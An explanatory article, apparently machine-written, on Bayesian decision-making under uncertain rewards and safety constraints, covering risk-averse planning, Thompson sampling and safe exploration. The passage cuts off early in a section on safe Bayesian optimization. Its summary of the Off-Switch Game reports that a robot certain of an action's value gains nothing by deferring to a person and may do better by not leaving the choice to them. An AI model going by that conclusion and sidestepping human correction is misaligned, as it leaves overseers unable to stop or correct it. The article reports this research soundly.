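# Bayesian inference for decisions under uncertain rewards and safety constraints

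## What a posterior adds to a single best estimate

Bayesian inference means giving each possible explanation of the data a probability, then revising those probabilities as evidence comes in, according to how well each explanation predicted it. In artificial intelligence, it can also guide the choices of a system that does not fully know what its actions will lead to or what its builders want from it. For example, a warehouse robot may have only a rough idea which floors are slippery, and a language model may train against a score that agrees with human judgement on most answers but goes wrong on some.

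Engineers commonly fit a single best guess, called a point estimate, and act as though it were true. Bayesian inference instead keeps every possible explanation and gives each one its probability given the data. Together, these probabilities form the posterior distribution. A posterior takes more computation than a point estimate, often much more, and some decisions would be the same with either.

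Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and observing the results. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses an online shop as its running example. The shop's software is the agent. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick a product to show, based on what it can see of the customer, and its reward is the profit. If each customer sees one product and leaves, the problem is a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. If each suggestion changes the customer's state and so affects what happens next, the problem is a Markov decision process.

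For many tasks, nobody can write down exactly what they want, so the agent works from a proxy reward, which may differ from the real aim. Designers may also impose a safety constraint, a limit on harm or cost that must hold regardless of the reward available. The constraint is stricter than a large penalty, because a big enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty.

### Twenty lifts without a drop

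Suppose a robot has tried a new way of lifting crates 20 times and has never dropped one. The maximum-likelihood estimate of its drop rate, meaning the rate that makes the observed data most probable, is zero. An agent that treated this estimate as the true rate would have no reason to avoid lifting crates over people's heads.

Bayes' rule gives a different answer:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

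Here h is an explanation and D is the data. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard terms. The prior, P(h), is the probability of the explanation before the data. The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability of the data if the explanation is true. The posterior, P(h | D), is the probability of the explanation given the data. P(D) is a normalizing constant that makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

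If the robot's failure rate is θ, the likelihood of 20 clean lifts is (1 − θ)²⁰. That is 82% for a rate of 1%, 36% for 5%, and about 1% for 20%. So the data are strong evidence against a rate of 20% and hardly any evidence against a rate of 1%. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the test, the posterior is a Beta(1, 21) distribution with density 21(1 − θ)²⁰. Its mean is 1/22, or 4.5%, which is the failure rate the robot would have if it had made two extra lifts and dropped one of them. Its 95% upper bound, found by solving (1 − θ)²¹ = 0.05, is about 13%.

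Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the usual error bar for a success rate, the square root of θ(1 − θ)/N with the observed rate put in for θ, shrinks to zero when every trial succeeds or every trial fails. They show this happening on a tool-use test for language models, where the error bar implies perfect certainty from only 20 questions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes an older remedy from drug safety, the "rule of 3", which sets the upper limit on an adverse event's risk at 3/n if the event never occurs among n patients. For n = 20 that limit is 15%, close to the Bayesian 13%, and it needs no prior.

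The prior matters with so little data. Someone who had good reason to think the failure rate was around 1%, and expressed this as a Beta(1, 99) prior, would get a posterior mean of 0.8% after the same 20 lifts. Both answers are legitimate because they start from different knowledge, but a reader of either number needs to know which prior went into it.

A posterior over failure rates also yields predictions. The posterior predictive is a prediction averaged over all explanations, each weighted by its posterior probability:

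P(y | D) = Σ P(y | h) × P(h | D)

with an integral in place of the sum when h is continuous. For the next single lift it equals the posterior mean, 4.5%. For longer stretches the two part ways. If the robot has to make 20 more lifts, the posterior predictive chance that all of them succeed is 21/41, or 51%. Plugging the mean rate of 4.5% into the same calculation gives (21/22)²⁰, only 39%. The plug-in figure is too gloomy because it leaves out the real possibility that the method is almost perfectly safe, in which case all 20 lifts will go well together. The maximum-likelihood figure is 100%.

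Whether the robot should attempt the next lift depends on how the constraint is worded. If the next lift must have less than a 5% chance of failing, the robot can go ahead, since its estimate is 4.5%. If the robot must be 95% sure that the underlying failure rate is below 5%, it has to stop, because the posterior still puts a 34% probability on rates above that. Meeting this stricter rule would take 58 clean lifts in total, 38 more than it has, and the posterior gives it about a 36% chance of completing those 38 without a drop. Gathering the evidence is therefore risky unless the robot can practise somewhere a dropped crate does no harm.

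### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even someone who knew the failure rate exactly could not say whether the next lift would succeed. This is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the outcome itself, which more data cannot remove. Not knowing whether the rate is 1% or 10% is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might put 50% on each answer in both cases, but checking a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

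They concede that the distinction may be irrelevant when an agent has to decide immediately, since a bet at even odds is the same bet in either case. It matters when the agent can refuse, wait, or gather more information.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each to mean several different mathematical quantities, and that this has led to confused methods. It proposes starting with the decision and its loss function (a measure of how bad each outcome would be), and defining uncertainty as the loss an agent expects even when it acts as well as its beliefs allow. For squared error, this uncertainty is the variance; other losses give other quantities. How much of the uncertainty is reducible then depends on how further data would change that expected loss.

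The robot example shows why we need to know the decision before calling a model's epistemic uncertainty low. With the same posterior, epistemic uncertainty accounts for about 4% of the variance in the outcome of one more lift, but about 48% of the variance in the number of drops in the next 20 lifts. The share is larger for 20 lifts because the unknown drop rate affects them all in the same direction, while the chance variation in each lift partly cancels out.

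### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot is uncertain about the reward for one of its two routes. Route A gives a certain reward of 5. Route B gives 10 with probability 0.9 and −30 with probability 0.1, if a bridge has washed out. Let X be the reward for a route under the posterior. For route B, X has mean 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 and standard deviation 12.

| Decision rule | Formula | Route A | Route B | Choice |
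|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | X under the most probable explanation | 5 | 10 | B |
| Expected value | E[X] | 5 | 6 | B |
| Lower confidence bound | E[X] − k × SD(X), here with k = 1 | 5 | −6 | A |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | average of X over the worst fraction q, here 10% | 5 | −30 | A |
| Chance constraint | highest E[X] among actions with P(X < 0) ≤ 5% | 0% chance of loss | 10% chance of loss | A |
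| Worst case over samples | lowest X among K explanations drawn from the posterior | 5 | −30 if any draw has the bridge out | A, usually |

The beliefs are identical in every row. Each of these rules has its own weakness, and the example is small enough to show them.

The lower confidence bound takes the least computation because it needs only a mean and a standard deviation. It penalizes spread above the mean as much as spread below it, so it would also lower the score of a route whose only surprise was an occasional very high reward. The multiplier k must also be chosen, and here B wins for any k below 1/12.

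CVaR looks only at the bad end. For a smooth distribution the recipe is to find the cut-off that bounds the worst tenth of cases and average everything at or below it. With lumps of probability the recipe can fail badly. By the definition that Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give for the cut-off, the figure for route B is 10, because B pays at least 10 with probability 0.9. Everything B can pay lies at or below 10, so the supposed tail average is just the ordinary mean, 6, and the danger has vanished from the calculation. They therefore use a form that works for any distribution:

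CVaR = max over σ of { σ − E[max(σ − X, 0)] / q }

With q = 0.1, every σ between −30 and 10 gives the correct value, −30. This matters in practice because planners usually receive a posterior over rewards as a finite list of samples. A smaller q makes the agent more cautious. Route B's CVaR is 10 − 4/q for q ≥ 0.1, so B has a higher CVaR than A only when the average covers more than the worst 80% of cases.

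A chance constraint is easy to explain to a regulator or a customer, but it ignores the size of the loss. At a limit of 15%, it would permit B even if the washed-out bridge caused a loss of 3,000 instead of 30.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) took the worst case over posterior samples in their experiments with robots that have incomplete reward functions. The agent draws K explanations h₁ to h_K and picks the action whose lowest payoff among them is highest. The rule has no explicit setting for caution, but K implicitly determines how cautious the agent is. With 10 draws there is a 35% chance that none of them has the bridge out, in which case the agent takes route B. With 50 draws the chance is about half a percent. As K grows, the probability of the worst explanation also has less effect on which action the agent picks. Wang and Zhou (2025), in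 *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, object to worst-case planning in general on these grounds, calling it inflexible when the adverse scenario is unlikely, and therefore prefer CVaR.

The right amount of caution depends on the stakes. Brown and colleagues give the example of a car, which should slow down when it meets an unfamiliar object in the road, and a vacuum cleaner, which should probably carry on when it meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. They also warn that a car that considers only the worst cases might never merge onto a busy highway. Their method maximizes a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR. In the route example with q = 0.1, the method chooses B only if the mean gets more than 35/36 of the weight, so even a small weight on the CVaR is enough to choose A.

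### When the spread drops out

If an agent maximizes expected reward, as in the expected-value row of the table, and its posterior over rewards will not change while it acts, then it can discard the posterior and keep only the mean.

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a short proof for Markov decision processes. Fix a policy π. How often the agent visits each state s depends on the policy and on how the world responds, and the reward has no influence on it. Write μ(s) for the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted. The value of the policy is then

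V(π, R) = Σ μ(s) × R(s)

which is linear in the reward R. Averaging over the posterior gives

E[V(π, R)] = Σ μ(s) × E[R(s)]

and this is the value of the same policy under the mean reward. It holds for every policy, so the best policy under the posterior and the best policy under the mean reward are the same. Ramachandran and Amir add that this policy also minimizes the expected shortfall against an agent that knew the true reward all along. The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* draws the practical moral: planning for the expected reward will "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve".

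The agent still needs the posterior here to compute the right mean. If the loss from the washed-out bridge rises from 30 to 60, the most probable payoff of B is still 10, so an agent that acts on the most probable explanation still takes B. But the mean payoff of B falls to 3, so an agent that maximizes expected reward now takes A, even without risk aversion. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the mean over the most probable value partly because posteriors over rewards tend to have several peaks, and the highest peak may represent the rest poorly. However, an agent that maximizes expected reward behaves the same way under a wide posterior as under a narrow one with the same mean.

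The proof assumes that the value is linear in whatever is uncertain. This assumption fails for the payoff if only results above some threshold count. For example, a courier who must score at least 8 to keep a contract should take route B even in the version where its mean is 3, because route A never reaches 8. The assumption also fails when the uncertainty is about how the world behaves. In the example of the 20 further lifts, a bonus of 100 for a clean run is worth 51 in expectation under the full posterior, but 39 if the agent plugs in the mean failure rate. An agent with an alternative worth 45 would therefore try for the bonus in the first case and take the alternative in the second. Risk aversion and safety constraints also break the equivalence, as the lower rows of the table show.

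### Paying to find out

The equivalence also fails when the agent can learn something before it commits. Suppose the delivery robot can check whether the bridge stands, which reduces its reward by 1. With probability 0.9 the bridge stands and the robot takes B for a reward of 10, and with probability 0.1 it doesn't and the robot takes A for 5. The average reward is 9.5, or 8.5 after subtracting 1 for checking, compared with 6 for the best choice without checking. B is the better option under both the most probable value and the mean, but neither estimate is enough to show that checking first is better than taking B. With the larger loss for a missing bridge, checking first is still worth 8.5, while the best choice without checking is worth only 5.

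Whether scouting is useful depends on which kind of uncertainty the 10% represents. If it were the chance of a rockfall on each trip, independent of everything a scout could see, the numbers in the table would be the same, but paying the fee of 1 would bring no benefit.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the same reasoning to human oversight. In their model a robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let a person decide. The robot wants what the person wants but is unsure of the action's value U to that person. If the person always decides correctly, the advantage of proposing over the robot's best alternative is

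Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

which is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign. To apply it to the routes, let U be the advantage of B over A: +5 with probability 0.9 and −35 with probability 0.1. The two terms are 4.5 and 3.5, so Δ is 3.5, precisely the gain from free information about the bridge. As the robot's uncertainty shrinks, so does Δ. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by proposing, and if it also believes that the person sometimes errs, it does better by not leaving the choice to them.

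The value of asking then depends on how good the person's judgement is. If the adviser on the bridge gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 8.5 − 8e, and it stops being worth the fee at an error rate of about 31%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler, where a big red off switch would be a bad idea. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for people of limited rationality, showing that some uncertainty on the robot's side is then necessary for it to leave the off switch alone. Uncertainty is not sufficient, though, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows how deference can fail even with a perfectly rational human. When the two sides see different things, a rational agent always defers to a better-informed person and never to a worse-informed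 one. Simply telling the person more or the agent less can backfire. Uncertainty about reward gives an agent a reason to ask only while it expects the answer to be better than its own guess.

### Optimism and pessimism

An agent can also learn by trying. Suppose the robot makes ten trips instead of one, in the version where the washed-out bridge gives a reward of −60. Taking route A every time brings 50. If the robot tries B once and then settles on whichever route is better, it gets 100 with probability 0.9, and −60 plus nine trips at 5, or −15, with probability 0.1. The average is 88.5. Route B is worse than A on average for a single trip, but it is worth trying here because the robot can use what it learns on the nine remaining trips.

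Many exploration methods get this behaviour by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, where a cautious agent would subtract it. The resulting score, E[X] + k × SD(X), is called an upper confidence bound. In this version B has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 21, so with k = 1 its optimistic score is 24 and its pessimistic score is −18, while route A scores 5 either way. The optimistic score is crude, since B can never yield more than 10, but it sends the robot where it has something to learn. Zhou and colleagues describe this method for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole functions. The agent tests next wherever the sum of predicted value and uncertainty is greatest.

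The posterior doesn't determine whether an agent should be optimistic or pessimistic about uncertainty. Optimism suits an agent that can survive its mistakes and learn from them, but pessimism is better when a mistake would be unacceptable. A constraint allowing at most a 5% chance of loss rules out even the first trip over the bridge, whatever might happen on the later nine. Unlike a fixed safety margin, pessimism about epistemic uncertainty fades as the agent learns. Wang and Zhou prove that when an agent takes the CVaR over its posterior, the gap between its cautious estimate of a policy's value and the true value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so four times the data halves the gap.

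### When the probabilities are wrong

All of these rules treat the posterior's probabilities as correct, so it matters whether those probabilities can be trusted. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, events to which an agent assigns a 10% probability should happen about one time in ten. The corresponding test for intervals is coverage, the share of stated 95% intervals that contain the true value.

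Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage on 80,000 simulated tests of between 3 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Intervals from the Beta posterior came close to their stated coverage at every size, as did the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula from 1927. The simulation slightly favored the Bayesian intervals because it drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution used as the prior, and real failure rates don't match a prior this well. Calibration is also not enough to make an estimate useful for decisions. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. For neural networks, exact posteriors are out of reach, and even calibration can be hard to achieve with the approximations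 engineers use instead.

A deeper problem is misspecification, which occurs when none of the explanations considered is true. The calculation for the lifting robot assumed one constant failure rate and independent lifts. If all 20 lifts took place on a dry floor and failures are more likely on wet floors, the 13% bound does not apply to wet floors. More lifts on the dry floor will narrow the posterior further, but the robot's added confidence will have little bearing on a job on a wet floor.

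The route example has the same weakness. The robot considered two possibilities, an intact bridge and a washed-out one. Suppose there was a third, with a probability of 1% and a cost of 500, and that its 1% should have come out of the share given to the intact bridge. With the original bridge cost of 30, the mean of route B then drops from 6 to 0.9 and the expected-value choice changes to A. Since the robot gave the third possibility a prior of zero, Bayes' rule keeps its posterior at zero however much evidence arrives. CVaR and worst-case sampling don't help either, because both consider only explanations with some posterior probability. *Inverse Reward Design* states that its own method cannot work well unless the prior gives weight to something reasonably close to the true reward. More generally, Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that a Bayes-optimal action is the best one given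 the agent's beliefs, regardless of how well those beliefs match the world.

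## Learning by trial and error: posterior sampling and risk-averse planning

Suppose a website can show one of two advertisements, A or B. A has had 50 clicks in 100 showings, and B has had 1 click in 3. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the best estimate so far, shows A. It then learns more about A and nothing about B, so it can stay with A forever, even if visitors would click on B 90% of the time.

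In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulated a greedy agent choosing among three actions that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If the agent starts with the worst action and succeeds twice, its estimate for that action stays above the 50% it assumes for the others, and it may never try them. Choosing at random now and then leads the agent to try every action, but wastes trials, because an action that is almost certainly bad gets as many random trials as one the agent knows little about.

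### Acting on a random draw

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, uses the posterior to decide how often to try each action. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, give the steps for yes/no rewards:

1. Start each action with a uniform prior over its success rate, which is Beta(1, 1).
2. After S successes and F failures, set that action's posterior to Beta(S + 1, F + 1).
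3. Draw one success rate at random from each action's posterior.
4. Take the action with the highest draw, record the result, and return to step 2.

In the example, the posteriors are Beta(51, 51) for A and Beta(2, 3) for B, with means of 50% and 40%. B's posterior is so wide that its draw is higher than A's about 32% of the time. This is also the posterior probability that B is the better advertisement, so the agent chooses each advertisement with a probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best. If the next showing of B gets a click, the probability of choosing B rises to 50%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 19%.

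The standard measure of success is regret, the total reward an agent loses by not taking the best action every time. Agrawal and Goyal prove that over T rounds with N actions, the expected regret of Thompson sampling is at most

(1 + ε) × Σ Δᵢ ln T / d(μᵢ, μ₁) + O(N/ε²)

Here μ₁ is the success rate of the best action, Δᵢ is the gap between it and the rate μᵢ of a worse action i, and the sum runs over the worse actions. ε is any number between 0 and 1. The quantity d(μᵢ, μ₁) = μᵢ ln(μᵢ/μ₁) + (1 − μᵢ) ln((1 − μᵢ)/(1 − μ₁)) measures how easy it is to tell the two rates apart from data. For two actions with rates of 50% and 40%, the leading term is about 5 ln T, or 34 lost clicks in a thousand rounds and 69 in a million. Choosing at random would lose 50 clicks in a thousand rounds and 50,000 in a million. The leading term matches a lower limit that Lai and Robbins had proved for bandit algorithms,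 so hardly any algorithm can do better in the long run. The remaining term can be large if the gaps are tiny, but a second bound, proportional to √(NT ln T), holds whatever the gaps are.

The proof requires that each action's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and that the agent sees each result immediately. It doesn't require the true rates to have come from the uniform prior, but a narrow prior can keep the agent from trying a good action. If a designer gave B a Beta(1, 99) prior and A was known to succeed half the time, the chance of B's first draw beating A would be about 1 in 10³⁰. Even if B was good, the agent would in practice never find out. The bound also applies to total reward, so it doesn't rule out a single disastrous trial.

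Whether Thompson sampling outperforms the upper confidence bound, the optimistic score from the previous section, depends on the problem. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that recommends 100 out of 1,000 items over 20,000 rounds. Thompson sampling's regret was 72, compared with 1,223 for a standard confidence-bound rule and 115 for the same rule after tuning. The untuned rule scores a list as though every item on it were as attractive as the data allow, which is very unlikely for all 100 at once. When the website recommended 10 out of 50 items, the tuned rule did better, with a regret of 160 compared with 183 for Thompson sampling.

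Thompson sampling also never takes an action whose only benefit is information. Russo and colleagues describe a game in which one of k actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, while an extra action gives at most ½ but reveals which action gives 1. The extra action can't be the best under any explanation, so the agent never takes it and tries the others one at a time. With k = 100, it needs about 50 tries on average instead of one. The delivery robot has the same problem. It takes route B if it draws an intact bridge and route A if it draws a washed-out one. In both cases it skips the check, which would reduce its reward by 1. Its average reward on a single trip is 5.9, compared with 8.5 for checking first.

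### Drawing a whole environment

In a sequential task, each action affects the state the agent faces next. The agent can keep a posterior over the reward and the next-state probabilities for every state and action. At the start of each episode, it draws one complete set of rewards and probabilities from the posterior, works out the best policy for that set, and follows it until the episode ends. It then updates the posterior with what happened. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace this method to work by Strens in 2000 and credit Osband and colleagues with the first bound on its Bayesian regret, in 2013.

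The agent has to act on one posterior sample for long enough to learn from it. Russo and colleagues consider an agent that starts in the middle of a long corridor and does not know which end has the reward. If it draws one sample per episode, it walks to one end and finds out. If it draws a new one at every step, it moves left or right at random. With 20 steps to each end and 20 steps per episode, it would then reach the reward about once in a million episodes.

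### Making the belief part of the state

A planner can do better than posterior sampling by treating its own future learning as one of the consequences of acting. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which Michael Duff developed in 2002, the state has two parts: the physical state s, and the belief φ. For an environment with finitely many states, φ can be a table of counts of how often each action led from each state to each other state, including the prior's pseudo-counts. The predicted probability of moving from s to s′ under action a is that move's share of the counts for s and a. Once the agent has seen the move, the count goes up by one. The best achievable value then satisfies

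V(s, φ) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, φ) × V(s′, φ′) }

where φ′ is the updated table and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An action that teaches the agent something leads to a better-informed φ′, so the equation prices information automatically and needs no exploration bonus.

In the example of the two advertisements, suppose A's rate is known to be exactly 50%, and B still has its Beta(2, 3) posterior. With two showings left, trying B first yields 0.9 clicks on average, while showing A twice yields 1. Solving the equation backwards from the last showing, we find that trying B first yields more clicks on average only if at least nine showings remain. Thompson sampling would try B 31% of the time in either case, because it doesn't account for how long the agent has left to use what it learns.

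Exact solutions are feasible only for tiny problems. If every state can lead to every other, then after t steps of one action the planner must consider n^t combined states, where n is the number of physical states. With five physical states and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion. Each step also adds to the counts, so the planner never returns to an earlier belief.

### A bonus that replaces doubtful rewards

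One shortcut is to plan in the average environment under the current belief, as though that belief would never change. This makes each plan cheap but removes the incentive to explore, so researchers usually add a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, object that the estimated reward is least reliable where the bonus is largest. Their method therefore shifts weight from one to the other:

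score = (1 − p) × estimated reward + p × E, with p = E / E_max

E measures epistemic uncertainty about the reward and the next state, for example as a scaled sum of posterior standard deviations. E_max is its largest value, usually set by the prior. In a region of the environment where p is 0.8, an error of 0.5 in the estimated reward changes the score by only 0.1. As data come in, p falls and the agent relies more on its reward estimates.

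Ma and Lee prove that, with high probability, regret over T steps grows no faster than √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 + S²A/(1 − γ)² for S states and A actions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best guarantee any algorithm can have. It dominates once T reaches S³A/(1 − γ), which is 25,000 steps for five states, two actions and γ = 0.99. They also prove a nearly optimal bound on the number of steps on which the policy falls short of the best one by more than a chosen amount.

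The test environments are small, with rewards that are rare or far away. In Chain, the agent has to advance through five states while often slipping back to the start. In Loop, it has to find the better of two closed circuits. Each score is the total reward from a 1,000-step run, averaged over 500 runs.

| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |
| Average environment plus a bonus (BEB) | 3,430 | 386 |
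| Posterior sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| Maximum reward assumed wherever data are lacking (RMAX) | 3,090 | 394 |
| Average environment, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |

The bonus clearly matters, but the new way of weighting it adds little on Chain, where two other bonus methods scored 3,465 and 3,462, within the margin of error. The advantage was larger on harder tasks. In a noisy version of DeepSea, a grid where finding the reward by random moves may take exponentially long, EUBRL with an exploratory prior solved every run at every size tested.

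The optimality proof covers a normal prior on rewards, but the experiments used a normal-gamma prior. Ma and Lee show that with a normal-gamma prior, a condition of the proof can fail when rewards are nearly deterministic. They also construct a two-action bandit whose prior is wrong but has low uncertainty. The bonus is then too small to make the agent explore, so the agent is very likely to keep taking the worse action indefinitely.

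### Planning against an adversary

All these agents maximize average reward, even if some runs go badly. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, instead maximize the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the total reward, which is its average over the worst fraction q of cases, for a chosen q. Total reward can be low because the environment turns out to be bad (epistemic uncertainty) or because the agent has bad luck in a good one (aleatoric uncertainty), and this objective covers both.

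Rigter and colleagues recast the problem as a game. After each action, an adversary may change the probabilities of the next states, but over the whole episode it can make any course of events at most 1/q times as likely as it really is, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. If q = 10%, the adversary can make a bad environment ten times as likely, or it can double that environment's probability and use the remaining factor of five to make bad luck within it more likely. Rigter and colleagues prove that the CVaR of a policy equals its average reward under the most harmful changes allowed by this limit. They search for a policy with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

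In the betting game, the agent starts with 10 units and has six chances to bet, without knowing its probability of winning. That probability averages 10/11 under the prior. In the driving task, a car has to reach its destination over four types of road with unknown travel times. Each result comes from 2,000 episodes, each in a new environment drawn from the prior.

| Task and objective | Average of worst 3% | Average of worst 20% | Overall average |
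|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, maximize the average | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 |
| Betting, q = 20% | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| Betting, q = 3% | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Driving, maximize the average | 5.56 | 21.46 | 50.16 |
| Driving, q = 20% | 18.91 | 27.76 | 38.33 |
| Driving, q = 3% | 23.51 | 25.41 | 29.56 |

Caution greatly reduces the average reward. At q = 3%, the bettor hardly bets, and average winnings fall by five-sixths. The car's worst cases improve fourfold, but its average reward falls by about 40%.

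An agent that planned with the average winning probability did much worse at q = 3%, and in its worst cases it ended with nothing. If the chance of winning were fixed at 10/11, six losses in a row would happen once in 1.8 million games. Under the full prior they happen in about 1.9% of games, because the same unknown rate governs every round, as it did for the robot's 20 further lifts.

Computation limits the method. The planner needed about 18 seconds per betting episode and over four minutes per driving episode at q = 3%. It also has to compute a posterior at every point in its search, which rules out complicated priors.

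### A penalty that fades with data

Wang and Zhou apply CVaR differently. At every step, their agent averages over luck within each possible environment and then takes the CVaR over environments, so only epistemic uncertainty counts against an action. The previous section gave the rate at which the resulting caution fades. Their 2025 theorem also says how large it is. For a fixed policy and plenty of data, the cautious value equals the true value, minus a penalty, plus random error that averages zero. Each state contributes to the penalty

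c × γ × (standard error of the estimated value of the next state)

and the total adds up these contributions over the states the agent will visit, with later ones discounted. The multiplier c depends only on risk aversion. It is 0 for an agent that takes the plain average, 0.80 for one that looks at the worst half of environments, 1.75 for the worst tenth and 2.67 for the worst hundredth.

The guarantee holds only on average, because a lucky data set can raise the estimate by more than the penalty lowers it. If only one state is uncertain, the cautious estimate is too high about 21% of the time when it averages over the worst half of the posterior, and about 4% when it averages over the worst tenth. The theorem also assumes known rewards, a finite number of states and independent observations.

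In practice, their agent draws about 1/q environments from the posterior and estimates the CVaR from those. With a single draw, this is Thompson sampling. They compared the two methods on Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes. When the chance of climbing out of a hole on each attempt was 10%, planning for the worst 1% of environments gave the lowest regret. When it was 60% or 80%, planning for the worst 20% was best. Caution helped more at the start than later. In a separate bandit experiment, the agent that planned for the worst 10% had the lowest regret near round 50,000 but the highest by round 200,000 because it had passed up chances to learn.

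### Is it rational to penalize ignorance?

Wang and Zhou's agent prefers known odds to unknown odds with the same average. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) implies that this preference is a mistake. Savage showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility under a single probability distribution. Such a person can be averse to risk, because their utility function can penalize large losses more than in proportion to their size. But they value a one-in-three chance the same whether the probability comes from a careful count or from complete ignorance.

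Daniel Ellsberg challenged this in 1961 with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first requires the probability of black to be below one third and the second requires it to be above. A curved utility function can't explain the choices either, since every bet has the same two outcomes, winning and losing.

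An agent that takes the CVaR over its posterior makes Ellsberg's choices. With a uniform prior over the number of black balls and the CVaR taken over the worst tenth of cases, it scores red at 33% and black at about 3%, and "black or yellow" at 67% and "red or yellow" at about 36%. Rigter and colleagues' agent would be indifferent within each pair, because its scores depend only on the overall distribution of rewards.

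Savage's defenders answer that the yellow ball pays the same on both sides of each pair, so it shouldn't affect the choice. Howard Raiffa added that anyone free to pick the color can choose between black and yellow by tossing a fair coin, which gives a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the urn contains. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler replied with axioms under which an agent keeps a set of distributions and judges each action by its lowest expected utility across the set. CVaR over a posterior has this form, where the set contains every reweighting of the posterior that the adversary's budget allows. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, the coin is worth tossing, as Raiffa said, because the toss removes the dependence on the unknown proportions, but a bet on black alone need not be as good as a bet on red. Ellsberg's own defense was that some people kept their choices even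 after they were shown the conflict with Savage's axioms and thought it over.

Savage's argument is strongest when the agent's prior expresses everything the agent has reason to believe. Engineers designing an agent often choose a Dirichlet or uniform prior because it makes the calculation easy, and some distrust of the resulting posterior is then reasonable. But penalizing posterior spread is a poor way to express that distrust, because a prior concentrated on the wrong values produces little spread and therefore a small penalty.

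The more practical objection is that an agent using CVaR can reverse its own plan. Suppose it judges plans by the average of the worst half of outcomes. A coin toss either pays 20 or leads to a fork, where the agent can take 5 for certain or accept an even chance of 0 or 12. Before the toss, the worst half of outcomes is everything that happens at the fork, so the agent plans to gamble there, which scores 6, rather than take the 5, which scores 5. If it reaches the fork and applies the same rule to the remaining outcomes, the gamble scores 0, so it takes the 5. If it foresaw this, it would pay up to 1 before the toss to commit itself to the gamble. An agent that maximizes expected utility never needs to do this, because the 20 it missed at the toss doesn't affect how it compares the options at the fork.

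Unknown odds can cause the same reversal. Suppose Ellsberg's bettor wins if the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, is told so and then chooses between red and black. The agent that evaluates bets by the worst tenth of its posterior plans to choose black. Once it is told that the ball isn't yellow, it scores red at about 34% and black at about 14%, so it chooses red.

Both methods avoid reversals when the odds are known. The adversary in Rigter and colleagues' game carries its remaining budget forward. In the coin example, it spends the whole budget sending the agent to the fork, so the agent faces the true odds there and gambles as planned. Wang and Zhou apply CVaR over environments again at every stage, which also keeps the agent consistent as long as its posterior stays fixed. Under that rule, the agent in the coin example plans from the outset to take the 5 and gives up the plan that scored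 6.

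## Tuning a flying robot without crashing it: safe Bayesian optimization

A website can afford to show a bad advertisement, but a flying robot may not survive a bad trial. A quadrotor is a small aircraft with four rotors, and how well it flies depends on controller settings that engineers usually adjust by hand. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, had an algorithm called SafeOpt adjust them in flight. Their controller computed how far the drone should tilt:

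tilt = k₁ × (position − target) + k₂ × velocity

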